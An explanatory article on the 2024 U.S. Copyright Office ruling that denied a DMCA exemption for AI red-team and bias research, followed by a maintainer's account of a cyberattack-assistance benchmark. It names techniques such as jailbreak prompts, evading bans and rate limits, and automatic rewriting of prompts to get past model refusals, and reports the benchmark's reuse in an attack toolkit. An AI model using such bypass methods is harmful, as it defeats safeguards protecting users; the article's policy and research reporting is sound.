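Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 U.S. law, generally forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. In 2023, Jonathan Weiss requested an exemption to let researchers study bias in generative AI. It would also have covered sharing the findings and methods, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

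Supporters included academics and the Hacking Policy Council, which advocates for legal protection of security and AI research. They broadened the request to cover "trustworthiness" research, including tests for discrimination and other harmful outputs. Longpre spoke at a hearing in April 2024. The supporters argued that researchers often have to bypass account requirements, rate limits, and a model's safeguards. They said some researchers had declined to do research because they feared legal trouble or losing their accounts.

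The opponents included organizations that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs. They argued that the exemption might cover any device containing AI, even a Blu-ray player, and that new law on AI should come from legislators. They also said the companies' terms of use were the real obstacle. A lawyer for a group of copyright owners told the hearing that the Office "can't immunize researchers from terms of service violations".

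The Register accepted much of this last argument. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), she found that the research was probably not copyright infringement. She still recommended denying the exemption, because the research probably did not violate Section 1201 and the harms came from companies' control over their own online services. An exemption would therefore not stop a company from closing a researcher's account.

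The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which the Register had to consult, disagreed with the recommendation. Like the Register, it thought that Section 1201 did not apply to most of the research, but it believed that certain prompts might violate the law and found the researchers' statements about a chilling effect convincing. The two agencies had heard the same testimony and differed mainly over whether Section 1201 caused the problems the researchers described.

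The Librarian followed the Register's advice in October 2024. The final rule (Federal Register, 2024) states that the rulemaking process is poorly suited to fundamental questions about new technology and that Congress should consider them.

Advocates for the exemption still welcomed part of the outcome. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* notes that, in the Office's view, three common techniques do not by themselves violate Section 1201: using jailbreak prompts, opening a new account after a ban, and bypassing limits on the number of requests. Harley Geiger, who co-wrote the post, had argued for the exemption at the hearing. The post warns that breaking encryption for research unrelated to security probably remains illegal, and that researchers may face claims under other anti-hacking laws. Opening a new account may also breach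 the company's terms.

Petitions for new exemptions in the next round were due on August 24, 2026, and supporters have until December 7 to submit evidence, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026).

### A benchmark that kept its MIT license

Some developers try to discourage misuse without restricting anyone. One is KL3FT3Z, who maintains a benchmark that tests whether AI models will help with cyberattacks. In the blog post *Red Team AI Benchmark v1.9.0*, KL3FT3Z reports seeing three uses of the benchmark in about a year. A researcher used it as intended, to evaluate 30 models and argue for AI-based defenses. Some people who published models without safeguards cited high scores as proof that the models would answer anything. Someone else built the benchmark into a closed-source attack toolkit.

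The maintainer kept the MIT License but added a line to the documentation listing the intended uses: authorized testing labs, commercial security assessments, AI security research and education. KL3FT3Z says the line is not legally enforceable and hopes people will enforce it informally, for example when they review papers or hire staff.

This account comes from one person, who names neither the models nor the toolkit. If it is accurate, both unwanted uses were easy to notice, because people advertised the scores and the maintainer could identify the copied code. A license that permitted only defensive research would have given the maintainer a legal argument against the toolkit's developer. But it would not have stopped someone who had never downloaded the benchmark from quoting a published score.

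Because the statement isn't binding, a researcher who isn't sure whether a project counts as "AI-security research" can still rely on the MIT License. However, the statement appears beside the word "MIT" in the documentation, so a cautious company lawyer might mistake it for a condition, and vague conditions can deter honest users.

The new version also saves a record when it rewrites a test prompt to get past a model's refusal. KL3FT3Z presents this as a form of accountability. The record may help honest researchers explain their results, but it stays on the user's computer, where a dishonest one can delete it.

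KL3FT3Z wrote the post the week of the new release, too early to know whether the statement had changed anyone's behavior. Someone could check later by counting how many newly published models have publishers who still advertise the models' scores as proof that they have no safeguards.
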